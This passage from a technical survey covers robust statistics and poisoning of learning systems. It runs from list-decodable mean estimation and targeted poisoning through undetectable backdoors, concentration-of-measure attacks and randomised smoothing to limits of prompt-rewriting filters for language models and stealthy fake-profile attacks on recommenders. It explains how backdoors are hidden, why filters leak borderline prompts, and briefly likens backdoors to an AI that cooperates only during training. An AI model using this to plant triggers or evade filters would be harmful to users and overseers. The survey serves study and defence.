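The method of Charikar and colleagues assumes the least, but the other two are better when fakes are rare, because their errors shrink to zero as the share of fakes does.

### When most of the data are false

Once half of the data are fake, the swap argument applies, and no single answer can be reliable. Charikar and colleagues therefore let the learner return a short list of answers, at least one of which must be nearly right, an approach called list-decodable learning. If 10% of the data are genuine, the rest can form only about nine other groups of the same size, so roughly ten answers can cover them all.

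Their theorem again assumes that the honest data have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. If a share α of the data is honest and there are at least d/α points, the list has on the order of 1/α entries, and the best one is within about σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the true mean. For α = 10%, that distance is about 5.5σ, again ignoring constants. By comparison, a typical honest point in 10,000 dimensions is 100σ from the mean.

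The algorithm gives each data point its own estimate and keeps all the estimates inside a small ellipse. False points can influence the estimates for genuine ones only by changing the shape of the ellipse. If they change it much, the algorithm detects them as outliers and removes them.

A few trusted examples can then pick the right entry, which Charikar and colleagues call semi-verified learning. Suppose two candidate means are 50σ apart. Along the line between them, an honest point usually falls within a few σ of the true mean, so one trusted point will normally show which candidate is better. For a list of m candidates, the number of trusted points needed grows only with log m. In a recommender, Alice's own ratings could serve as the trusted data, much as they shift weight towards the honest profiles in linear filtering.

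A learner can use trusted data to choose the best entry in the list, but this doesn't make the entry more accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced low-accuracy lists, so the semi-verified learners built on them had large errors too. For some tasks the original guarantee is almost useless. Charikar and colleagues give the example of linear classification, where their bound on the loss is of the order of 1/√α and α is the fraction of honest data. When 10% of the data are honest, that is about 3.2, while a classifier that gives every input a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69.

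### Attacks aimed at one test case

The attacker in Kearns and Li's theorem wants to raise the overall error. A seller who wants to put one product in front of one customer needs only one wrong answer, and can aim all her corrupted examples at it. Chornomaz and colleagues mention a business that adds fake likes and comments to a social network to reach particular users. In the formal model, the attacker sees the training data and the test input, then replaces up to a share η of the training examples. The error is the share of test inputs on which she can cause a wrong answer.

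Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) proved in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* that learning is still possible if the attacker's share of the data shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, for example from a thousand hostile examples in a million to ten thousand in a hundred million. The learner can also issue certificates for its predictions. But if the attacker's share stays fixed, she can in the worst case push the expected error to 100%.

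The harm that a fixed share η of corrupted data can do depends on the VC dimension, d. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves the d × η law for data that some rule fits perfectly, using a learner based on partition voting. Suppose the learner has a million examples, 100 of them corrupted, and d is 10. It splits the data into 700 parts of about 1,430 examples and trains a classifier on each. With a good learning method, a classifier trained on clean data would be wrong on at most about 0.7% of inputs. The attacker can control at most 100 votes, so the majority can be wrong about an input only if at least 250 of the other classifiers are also wrong about it. This can happen on at most about 2% of inputs.

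Without an attacker, a learner could use all million examples and have an error of about 0.001%, so the protection makes the error much larger. But no other method can do much better in the worst case, because rare types of input are as easy to corrupt as the memorised facts in the lethal dose example. Suppose ten such types have about 100 examples each in the million. The attacker can replace all the examples of whichever type the test input belongs to, which means changing only 0.01% of the data. She can therefore cause an error on any of the ten types, which together make up 0.1% of inputs.

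The gap between targeted and untargeted attacks grows with the VC dimension, d. A linear classifier with 10,000 features has a VC dimension of about 10,000, so to keep the targeted error near 10%, the hostile share of the data would have to be on the order of 0.001%, compared with Kearns and Li's limit of 9.1%.

When no rule fits the data perfectly, a small attack can also greatly increase the error of a learner that makes no random choices. Suppose half of all people like a film, and a system predicts a random person's opinion from the majority of a million votes. It will be wrong half the time even without an attack. The number of likes is usually within 1,000 of 500,000, so an attacker who knows the person's opinion can usually reverse the majority by changing at most 0.1% of the votes, making the system wrong almost every time. Hanneke and colleagues proved that some attack of this kind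 can at least double the best achievable error of any deterministic learner.

Random choices fix this by removing the sharp threshold. Suppose the system's chance of predicting "like" rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the share of likes goes from 47% to 53%. Changing 0.1% of the votes then shifts that chance by less than 2 percentage points. Chornomaz and colleagues designed a learner that chooses a rule at random, with better-fitting rules more likely to be chosen. This is also a standard technique for protecting privacy. They proved that a learner can keep the same guarantee even if the attacker sees its random numbers before she acts.

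*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) showed that checking that every submitted example is true may not protect a learner. Suppose a program has to learn the range of temperatures at which a device fails, and in fact the device never fails. One possible learner predicts failure in the widest range that nobody has tested. An attacker who wants it to predict failure at 20.5 degrees can submit true reports of the device working at other temperatures until the widest untested range is the one around 20.5. This attack does not work on a learner that predicts failure only in the smallest range containing all the reported failures.

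Blum and colleagues proved that no learner can robustly learn linear rules with two or more features if the attacker can add unlimited correctly labelled examples and examples may lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. If there is a gap around the boundary, robust learning is possible, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The support vector machine, a popular method for learning linear rules, can need exponentially many examples even when the gap is large and the attacker adds only one example.

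Limiting the number of examples an attacker can add helps a great deal. If the attacker adds t correctly labelled but maliciously chosen examples, a learner needs on the order of dt/ε honest ones, ignoring logarithmic factors. Hanneke and colleagues' theorem gives the same relation when the attacker's share is t divided by the size of the dataset. In the worst case, then, restricting the attacker to correctly labelled examples hardly improves the guarantee.

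### Hidden triggers

An attacker may also be able to alter the finished model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study backdoors, changes that make a model behave differently on a secret trigger input. They define security against backdoors through a game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function from a known class.
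2. A random draw from the source determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to determine which.

The defender can examine the function in full and knows the source of inputs. A class is defendable if some strategy wins with high probability against every attacker, even one who knows the strategy. The game gives the defender a particular input to judge because Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that backdoors can be undetectable to someone who has only the model. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the original and altered functions symmetrical, and the defender could only guess.

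With unlimited computing time, whether a defence can work depends almost entirely on the VC dimension, d. Christiano and colleagues proved that if a backdoor changes a share ε of inputs, the best defender fails with a probability of the order of d × ε, so defence works when ε is much smaller than 1/d. In their strategy, the defender labels random inputs with the suspect function and learns a new function from them. Suppose d is 10, the backdoor changes one input in 100,000, and the defender uses 20,000 random inputs. The chance that the backdoor changed none of them is at least 80%. The defender repeats this many times, and if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect one on the input being checked, that input is probably a trigger. In this example, the strategy fails at most about 0.15% of the time. Large neural networks have an enormous VC dimension, so for them the theorem helps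 only against backdoors that affect an extremely small share of inputs.

The method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class, an efficient defender can protect it. The reverse isn't always true, since some classes are easier to defend than to learn.

Decision trees are a case where a defender can guard against a backdoor without learning anything. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path ends in a leaf that gives the answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and inputs are random strings of bits. A leaf that takes at least 20 questions to reach receives at most about one input in a million, so all such leaves together receive at most 0.1% of inputs. If a backdoor changes fewer than one input in a trillion or so, the trigger must be at least 20 questions deep in either the original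 tree or the altered one. A random input almost never goes that deep in the original tree, so the trigger is nearly always that deep in the altered one. The defender can therefore count the questions and reject any input that needs 20 or more.

For programs in general, no efficient defence exists if two cryptographic assumptions hold. Christiano and colleagues proved this for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which can represent any reasonably fast computation on inputs of a fixed length. One assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The other is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Such an obfuscator rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equally long programs with identical behaviour it started from.

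In the proof, the original function gives answers that look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker makes a version of the key that works everywhere except on the trigger, and stores a wrong answer for the trigger separately. Obfuscation hides that the program treats the trigger differently from other inputs. The altered key contains no usable information about the correct answer, so the stored wrong answer looks as plausible as the correct one. An efficient defender can therefore do only negligibly better than tossing a coin.

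Neither assumption has been proved. Proving that one-way functions exist would also show that P is different from NP, which was still an open question in December 2026. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an obfuscator in 2021, but its security depends on further assumptions about which problems are hard. If one of these turned out to be false, their proof of security would no longer hold, though another construction might still work. The result is therefore conditional, unlike the VC-dimension theorem.

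Detection also depends on what the defender knows. Anyone with the original key could calculate the correct answer and detect the trigger at once. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to a model's training process might help in a similar way. They designed the game partly as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates during training but not afterwards, but they acknowledge that nothing in that situation corresponds to the random choice of trigger.

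### Varied users and large models

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues argue in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) that no large model can be both highly accurate and secure. They say that such models learn from unverified users, memorise data using a huge number of parameters, and serve people who differ widely. They expect secure training to be at least as hard as estimating a mean from partly false data, because training repeatedly averages the adjustments computed from different users' data. The best possible accuracy of such an estimate falls as the number of dimensions grows and as users become more varied.

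Their first premise is strongest for recommenders, which have no substitute for data from users. For language models, El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that a billion people writing 300 words a day produce about a hundred times as many words in a decade as all the world's books contain. Social media conversations made up 50% of the training data for Google's PaLM model and web pages 27%, compared with 13% for books and 4% for Wikipedia. A developer could still use less text and check it better. How much accuracy the model would lose has to be measured, because it can't be derived from theorems about means.

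High dimension is an obstacle mainly because there are too few people to supply the data, so the premise about dimension is only partly right. In Charikar and colleagues' theorem, the error depends on how much honest data vary in any one direction, not on the number of dimensions. But the theorem requires at least as many data points as dimensions. If each user counts as one point, a model with a trillion parameters would need at least a trillion users. With fewer points, honest data will by chance vary a great deal in some directions, and fake data can go undetected there.

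Some experiments support the concern about memorisation. Gao and colleagues tested nearest neighbours, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network against targeted poisoning. More accurate methods, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable, and two standard ways of reducing overfitting did not help. Gao and colleagues suggest that models that memorise their data may be easier to mislead about a particular input.

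The weakest part of the argument is the step from estimating means to training models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call it very unlikely that secure training is easier than secure mean estimation, but they do not prove it. Many different sets of parameters can produce the same outputs, so a model could have a large error in its parameters and still perform well. A developer can also avoid averaging everyone's data, for example by training separate models and taking a vote among them, or by using a small trusted dataset.

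The premise that users vary is hardest to avoid when everyone receives the same answer. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use the example of completing a sentence about the greatest tennis player of all time. Honest people would name different players, so a thousand fake fans of one player look just like a thousand real ones. Fakes are much easier to spot when nearly all honest people agree, as they usually do about what a photograph shows. A recommender can also give different people different answers. DSybil, for example, looks for a few guides who share a user's taste, and its guarantee doesn't require everyone else to agree with that user.

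## Theorems on how little an attacker has to change

Kearns and Li's theorem concerns the share of the data that an attacker controls. Other theorems concern how far she has to alter an input, or how many training examples she has to replace, before the system makes a mistake. Several show that small changes defeat every classifier. They rest on concentration of measure, the geometric fact that in a space with many dimensions, almost every point can lie close to any set that isn't tiny.

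### Why most inputs lie near an error

If inputs have 10,000 independent yes-or-no features, each as likely to be 1 as 0, and a classifier gets 1% of these inputs wrong, then changing about 303 features is enough to turn 99% of inputs into misclassified ones. By comparison, two random inputs differ in about 5,000 features.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, get results like this from an inequality that Talagrand published in 1995. If the errors make up a share p of all inputs, the share of inputs within b changes of an error is at least

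*1 − e^(−b²/n) / p*

where n is the number of features. For p = 0.01 and a target of 99%, e^(−b²/n) has to be 0.0001, so b is √(10,000 × ln 10,000), or about 303.

A simple example shows why. The number of ones in 10,000 fair coin flips is usually within 100 of 5,000, and about 1% of inputs have 5,116 ones or more. Suppose these are the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. An attacker who starts from an input with 5,000 ones has to turn only 116 zeros into ones. Even an input with as few as 4,884 ones, which is unusually low, needs only 232 changes. No other set containing 1% of the inputs is harder to reach, so the best possible bound for fair coins is about 232 changes. Talagrand's inequality gives a larger number because it covers independent features of any kind.

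The attacker has to choose her changes carefully. If she flips 303 features at random, she gets another random input, and the chance of an error is still 1%.

The table shows how many features she has to change to reach an error from 99% of inputs.

| Number of features | If 1% of inputs are errors | If one input in a million is an error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 (30%) | 43 (43%) |
| 10,000 | 303 (3%) | 429 (4.3%) |
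| 1,000,000 | 3,035 (0.3%) | 4,292 (0.4%) |

Cutting the classifier's error rate by a factor of 10,000 multiplies the number of changes an attacker must make by only 1.4. Adding features helps the attacker, because the number of changes grows only with the square root of the number of features, so the attacker has to change a smaller fraction of them.

A perfect classifier has no errors to reach, so this proof doesn't apply to it. Shafahi and colleagues closed that gap in 2018 by counting any change of answer as a success for the attacker. Their theorem treats an image as a point in a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1, and measures a change by its straight-line length. Suppose the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to some class. As Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate the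 result, the share of that class's images that are already misclassified or within a change of length s of another answer is at least

*1 − U × e^(−πs²) / (2πs)*

where U is the highest density that the class's images reach anywhere in the cube. If the images are spread evenly, U is 1, and changes of length 1 are enough for 99.3% of them. Two random points in the cube for colour images of 224 × 224 pixels are about 158 apart.

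### Replacing training examples

A whole training set can also be treated as one point, with each labelled example as a coordinate, so a set of 10,000 examples has 10,000 coordinates. If the examples are independent, the same inequality applies.

Suppose a spam filter trains on 10,000 examples, and 1% of the training sets it might receive would make it misclassify a particular email. For 99% of possible training sets, an attacker can cause that mistake by replacing about 303 examples. The honest source could have produced every replacement, so all the labels are correct. If the number of replacements can vary between training sets, she can succeed every time by replacing an average of about 152. The theorem assumes that she sees the whole training set before choosing her replacements and that the learner makes no random choices.

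The theorem also assumes that the outcome was in some doubt before the attack. If 70% of people like a film and a system follows the majority of 10,000 votes, an attacker has to change about 2,000 votes to reverse the result. This is consistent with the theorem, because the chance that an honest sample would contain a majority of dislikes is below one in 10^300. At that probability, the inequality guarantees success only after almost 3,000 changes. For the same reason, partition voting can give large certificates when almost any clean dataset would have led to the same answer.

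### Whether real data are spread out enough

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so they are far from independent. People also recognise photographs easily after small changes, which suggests that not every classifier has to be fragile. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal and colleagues (2023) prove that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are localised, meaning roughly that most images of some class fit into a tiny part of the space of possible images. If people are robust classifiers, natural images are probably localised. In that case U is enormous and Shafahi and colleagues' bound is uninformative. Localisation alone doesn't make a robust classifier possible, though, because the classes also have to be far enough apart.

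Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this on photographs of seeds and food and on AI-generated images. They drew a box around the images of each class and calculated the box's volume. For seed photographs of 96 × 96 pixels, the typical box filled on the order of e^(−80,000) of the space. The estimate is rough, because most of the images were altered copies of a few hundred originals, and 30,000 images are few for measuring a volume in 27,648 dimensions. But the bound would be useless even if the true volume were vastly larger.

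Attacks nevertheless became easier as resolution rose. For a classifier based on OpenAI's CLIP image model, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the seed photographs it had classified correctly. This fell tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels, where the typical change was about a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. The total length of the change roughly doubled, however, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. The mean squared change is probably the fairer measure of what a person would notice, since it stays the same when an altered picture is enlarged. The researchers leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of neural networks.

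In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched real image datasets for a set of errors that would be as hard as possible for an attacker to reach, then compared it with the errors of a classifier trained to resist attacks. The attacker could change every pixel value by up to 30% of its full range for handwritten digits and 3% for small photographs.

| | Errors without attack | Errors under attack |
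|---|---|---|
| Digits: hardest set found | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| Digits: trained classifier | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| Photographs: hardest set found | 14.2% | 29.2% |
| Photographs: trained classifier | 12.7% | 53.0% |

The digit classifier was already close to the best set of errors the search had found. For photographs, the geometry of the data doesn't seem to force an error rate above about 29%, so something else must explain the rest of the 53%. There may still be no practical way to train a classifier that reaches 29%, because the search found only a set of errors, not a way to learn a classifier that makes exactly those errors. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), a more accurate measure of concentration later strengthened the conclusion that concentration explains only a small part of the weakness of image classifiers.

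In 2018, Fawzi and colleagues tried to connect the theory to realistic images. They proved that every classifier is vulnerable on images from a generator that smoothly turns normally distributed random numbers into pictures. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) argues that the theorem needs the random numbers behind different classes to be close together, which may not be true of real images.

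None of this affects the theorem about training sets, which assumes that the examples are independent of each other but nothing about what each one looks like. Similarly, in recommenders, one person's ratings depend heavily on each other, which collaborative filtering relies on, but the profiles of two strangers may be close to independent.

### Networks with random weights

Some recent theorems avoid assumptions about the data by assuming instead that the network's weights are random. They hold for any fixed input, but they describe a network before it is trained.

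A very simple network shows why such networks are fragile. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 inputs, all 1 or −1, by a random weight of 1 or −1, and answers yes if the sum is positive. The positive and negative terms mostly cancel out, so the sum is usually within 200 of zero. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every input by 0.02 in whichever direction moves the sum towards zero. Together these shifts move the sum by 200, which is usually enough to reverse the answer. In general, the necessary change is about 1/√d of the input's length, where d is the number of inputs.

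Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved that small changes can also reverse the answers of random convolutional networks. These changes can be larger than 1/√d of the input's length, and the proof gives no way to find them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) reduced the size to about 1/√d for inputs with few values close to zero. It also showed that an attacker can find such a change with at least 95% probability by applying a single step of gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, to the input. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, layers that don't widen too much, and smooth activation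 functions, which rules out the popular ReLU.

These results make the fragility of networks less surprising, but they apply to untrained networks, which nobody uses to recognise pictures, and training might remove the weakness. The proofs Daniely mentions for trained networks cover only those with two layers.

### Randomised smoothing

Guarantees against small input changes also exist. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved one for randomised smoothing with noisy copies of an image. It works for any classifier, including very large neural networks. The noise in each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the winning answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, no change to the image shorter than R can alter the result, where

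*R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))*

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the two terms are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. A change of that length could alter 1,000 pixel values by about 9 brightness levels each, or every value in a 224 × 224 pixel colour image by less than one level each.

The proof considers the classifier that would be easiest to fool, given only that 99% of the noisy copies of a panda picture get the answer "panda". The other 1% could lie anywhere, and the worst case is that they all lie on one side, beyond a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations away. If the attacker moves the picture straight towards this boundary, the share of wrong answers grows and reaches one half after 2.33σ, which is 1.16. For any other arrangement of the errors, she has to move it at least as far. Cohen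 and colleagues also prove that the formula is the best possible, because the classifier with the flat boundary changes its answer just beyond R.

Concentration of measure gives the same number, but as an upper bound. If the attacker could alter each noisy copy separately, she could turn half of them into errors with changes of at most 1.16, wherever the errors lay. But she has to make a single change to the picture before the system adds its noise, so she needs a change of at least 1.16.

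The table shows Cohen and colleagues' 2019 results on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system classified correctly with a guarantee that no change up to the stated length would alter the classification.

| Length of change | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
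| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Later methods increased the certified lengths, partly by training the classifier on attacked images, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022).

Computing time is one limit, because the system has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, as PORE does for recommendations. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the 99.9% confidence bound shows only that p₁ is above 0.99993, which limits R to about 3.8σ. A million copies raise the limit to only about 4.35σ. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) still describes provable defences, including smoothing, as often impractical because of the computation they require.

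High dimension is another limit. Suppose the attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8 levels, which is hard to notice. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, the Euclidean length of the change can reach 1.7 on a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels. To guarantee its answer against such a change, a classifier that is right on 99% of noisy copies needs noise with a standard deviation σ of about 0.75. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the length can reach 12.2 and σ has to be about 5.2, five times the full range of a pixel value.

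Cohen and colleagues reply that larger pictures can tolerate more noise. Averaging blocks of 7 × 7 pixels would cut the noise from 5.2 back to 0.75, so higher resolution doesn't in itself make the problem harder. But the averaged picture would have only 32 × 32 pixels, and noise of 0.75 would still hide much of its detail. Smoothing therefore works much better against changes that are small in total than against faint changes to the whole picture.

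### Filters that rewrite prompts

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on filters that rewrite prompts before they reach a language model. Each prompt has a harm score, and a prompt is acceptable if its score is below a threshold τ. The theorem says that a filter cannot have all three of these properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewrites.
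- It leaves every acceptable prompt unchanged.
- It is complete, meaning that every prompt has a score below τ after filtering.

The theorem assumes that the harm score is continuous too, that both acceptable and harmful prompts exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it isn't split into separate pieces.

Suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is the number itself, and the threshold τ is 0.5. The filter leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Since the filter is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, whose score isn't below the threshold.

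The general proof works the same way. A continuous filter that leaves all acceptable prompts unchanged must also leave unchanged any prompt that has acceptable prompts arbitrarily close to it. At least one such prompt lies outside the acceptable region, because otherwise the region would be a separate piece of the space. That prompt scores at least τ, since it isn't acceptable, and at most τ, since prompts scoring below τ lie arbitrarily close to it. It therefore scores exactly τ, and the filter leaves it unchanged.

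Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean, so the mathematics is sound. But the harm that the basic theorem proves unavoidable is very small. In the example, a filter could replace every prompt x above 0.5 with 1 − x, turning 0.9 into 0.1. This filter is continuous, leaves acceptable prompts unchanged and fails only at 0.5. An operator willing to alter a few acceptable prompts can avoid even that failure, for example by replacing every prompt above 0.49 with 0.49.

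A stronger theorem guarantees that some clearly harmful prompts get through if a further condition holds. Let G be the steepest rate at which the harm score rises at the threshold, ℓ the highest rate at which the score changes along the filter's own moves, and K the largest factor by which the filter can stretch the distance between two prompts. The condition is that G is greater than ℓ(K + 1). This fits a filter that moves prompts mostly in directions where harm hardly changes. If the filter moves them straight towards lower harm, ℓ is usually about as large as G and the condition fails.

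The researchers tested this by measuring harm scores for an older OpenAI model at 82 points on a grid. To satisfy the condition, they designed a filter that moved almost at right angles to the direction of falling harm. The theorem predicted that three points would remain harmful, and they did. But when a filter could jump up to eight grid steps towards safety, none of the 66 harmful points remained harmful.

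Real prompts are strings of separate characters, and no continuous path joins two different strings, so the premise of a connected space fails for them. If the only prompts in the example were 0.45 and 0.55, a filter could leave the first unchanged and replace the second with the first, and there would be no borderline prompt for it to fail on. Bhatt and colleagues answer that any finite set of measured scores fits some continuous function on a connected space. This is true, but the prompt whose existence their theorem then proves may lie between real prompts, in which case nobody could type it.

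They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts. If a filter is complete and leaves acceptable prompts unchanged, it must give at least two prompts the same rewrite, because it turns a harmful prompt into an acceptable one that it would also leave as it is. For most operators this isn't a defect, since a filter that replaces every harmful prompt with the same harmless sentence has this property.

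The theorem also doesn't apply to filters that refuse prompts outright, because their output jumps at the threshold between prompts they pass unchanged and prompts they block. Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exempt such filters, along with safety training and checks on the model's output. A filter that refuses prompts must still recognise which ones are harmful. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some language models no filter that runs much faster than the model can do this reliably.

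### Attackers with limited computing power

Most of these theorems show that a harmful change exists, but not that anyone could find it. Cryptography has long relied on this difference. An attacker with unlimited time can try every key, and so break any system that encrypts long messages with a short key, but real attackers have limited time.

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) proved that a classifier can benefit in the same way. They start with any task and a classifier that small changes can fool, and attach a short digital signature to every input. Anyone can check a signature with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can produce one. The new classifier refuses any input whose signature doesn't match and otherwise gives the old classifier's answer.

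An attacker who alters the input now needs a new signature. With unlimited computing power, she can try every possible signature, and because a signature is short, the total change is still small. A realistic attacker, whose computing power is limited, can't find a valid signature if certain functions are as hard to reverse as cryptographers believe. If the inputs with 10,000 coin flips were signed, the error rate would stay at about 1% against the realistic attacker, but the unlimited one could still raise it to 99%.

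Each input carries its own public key so that the classifier needs no outside information. The construction therefore also has to stop an attacker from replacing that key with her own. Garg and colleagues store the key in an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy that replacing the key would take more changes than the attack budget allows.

Limiting an attacker's computing power can make a classifier far more robust even when it can't refuse suspicious inputs. Garg and colleagues also constructed a task where the classifier must answer yes or no. Its error rate is almost zero against attackers with limited computing power and about 50%, no better than guessing, against unlimited ones. According to *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025), Tramèr showed in 2022 that detecting altered inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly if one ignores computing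 time.

They also proved a converse, that if computing limits make a real difference to a classifier's robustness, and an efficient program can generate the task's inputs, then there must be problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, even in typical cases. Any defence of this kind therefore depends on unproved assumptions, as most cryptography does. Similar assumptions helped the attacker hide a trigger in the game about backdoors, but here they help the defender.

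Computational hardness doesn't always stop an attacker. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that when the features are independent, an efficient algorithm can find the small changes that must exist by concentration of measure. This result covers the original coin-flip inputs but not the signed ones, because the signature depends on all the other features.

Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect practical tasks such as image classification. A signature shows that nobody has altered a file since it was signed, so it can't help if the attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign before the camera photographs it. It doesn't stop fake profiles either, since an attacker who opens an account can sign her own ratings.

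## Attack experiments on defended systems

Researchers test most defences by attacking a copy of a system and measuring how much its outputs change. They have also attacked a few systems that have proofs of robustness, which is a good way to find out what those proofs do not cover.

### Detectors and robust algorithms on MovieLens

Much of the early work used MovieLens 100K, a dataset with 943 users. Experimenters added fake profiles, ran the recommender again and compared its predictions for a target film before and after. A 1% attack meant adding nine or ten fake profiles.

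Nearest-neighbour recommenders without a defence were easy to manipulate. An average attack could lift a film with a typical rating of 3.6 to the top of the five-point scale. Attackers who knew the algorithm did better. At an attack size of 2%, their strongest attack got the target film into the top ten for 65% of users, compared with 3% for an average attack.

One defence is to train a detector on genuine and fake profiles. Researchers tried three standard classifiers, using features such as how far a profile's ratings lie from each film's mean. The best, a support vector machine, eliminated the effect of average attacks smaller than 10%. All three also removed some genuine profiles, but this raised the recommender's average error by less than 0.05 of a star. The test was fairly easy, though, because the classifiers had been trained on average attacks.

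Detectors that learn without labelled examples usually sort profiles into groups and delete the most suspicious group. One such detector picked the wrong group about 20% of the time, even though the experimenters had given it the number of fakes to look for. Another raised the error of an unattacked system by about 10% because it deleted genuine users.

Attackers can also adapt. Recommenders that replace individual neighbours with the averages of large groups resisted ordinary average attacks quite well, but researchers then made the fake profiles as different from each other as possible, so that they no longer fell into one group. At an attack size of 5%, an average attack increased the number of predicted ratings of 4 or more by about 10%, and the more varied version by 40%. In general, attacks built to avoid detection lost little of their strength and were much harder to find.

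Sandvig and colleagues changed the recommender itself to one that learns association rules, such as "people who like these two films also like this third one", and ignores combinations that appear in too few profiles. At attack sizes below 15%, the target film reached only 0.1% of users, compared with 80–100% for a nearest-neighbour recommender. However, the new recommender was able to recommend fewer films, and it failed against segment attacks. It probably failed because every profile in a segment attack contains the same few films, which creates the rule the attacker needs, whereas an average attack spreads its other ratings over random films, so few combinations recur.

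None of these defences had a proof of robustness, so their failures did not contradict any theorem. Linear filtering does have a proof, and it stayed within its proved bound when Yan and Van Roy tested it on Netflix ratings.

### Profile attacks from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have often assumed that an attacker needs fake accounts equal to at least 1% of a service's users, which is a lot on a large service. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested attacks with a tenth of that or less. Their fake profiles link the target item to a second item that more easily interests the intended audience. On Amazon book data with 21,965 users, ten fake profiles got the target book into the top 20 recommendations for 1.1% of the targeted readers, and five did so for 0.4%. An earlier attack with the same number of profiles reached none of them.

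These readers had similar tastes. When the researchers chose the audience at random, ten fake profiles reached only 0.4% of it. The results on a larger MovieLens dataset are also less convincing. The target's hit rate, the share of users who see it, rose from 5.8% to 6.2% with a single fake profile. Much of that difference could be chance, because the hit rate without any attack was 5.4% in one set of runs and 5.8% in another.

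Mao and colleagues also tested whether detectors could find the fake users. A detector that guesses will rank a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine user half of the time. A published detector did so at most 22% of the time. The fakes were therefore distinguishable, because the detector usually rated them as less suspicious than genuine users. An operator who noticed this could reverse the ranking and be right at least 78% of the time.

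A simple detector based on which items appear together was right 72% of the time. A weaker form of the attack reduced this to 61%, about the same as for the earlier attack, but the weaker form's hit rate was 0.40%, down from 0.74%. The attack therefore lost nearly half of its effect in avoiding detection, much more than the older experiments would suggest. Mao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and do not claim that their attack can evade every detector.

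*Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that produces fake profiles with a diffusion model, the type of generator behind many AI image tools. With fake profiles equal to 1% of users, the attack promoted unpopular items to more people than any of five earlier attacks did, on all three datasets and all five recommenders. In one case it more than doubled the best earlier result, but only from 0.39% to 0.83% of users.

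These fakes scored as more typical than genuine users on several anomaly measures, but they also differed much less from each other. On one standard measure of distance from the average profile, the variance among the fakes was about a twelfth of that among genuine users. A detector that looked for groups of suspiciously ordinary profiles might detect them well.

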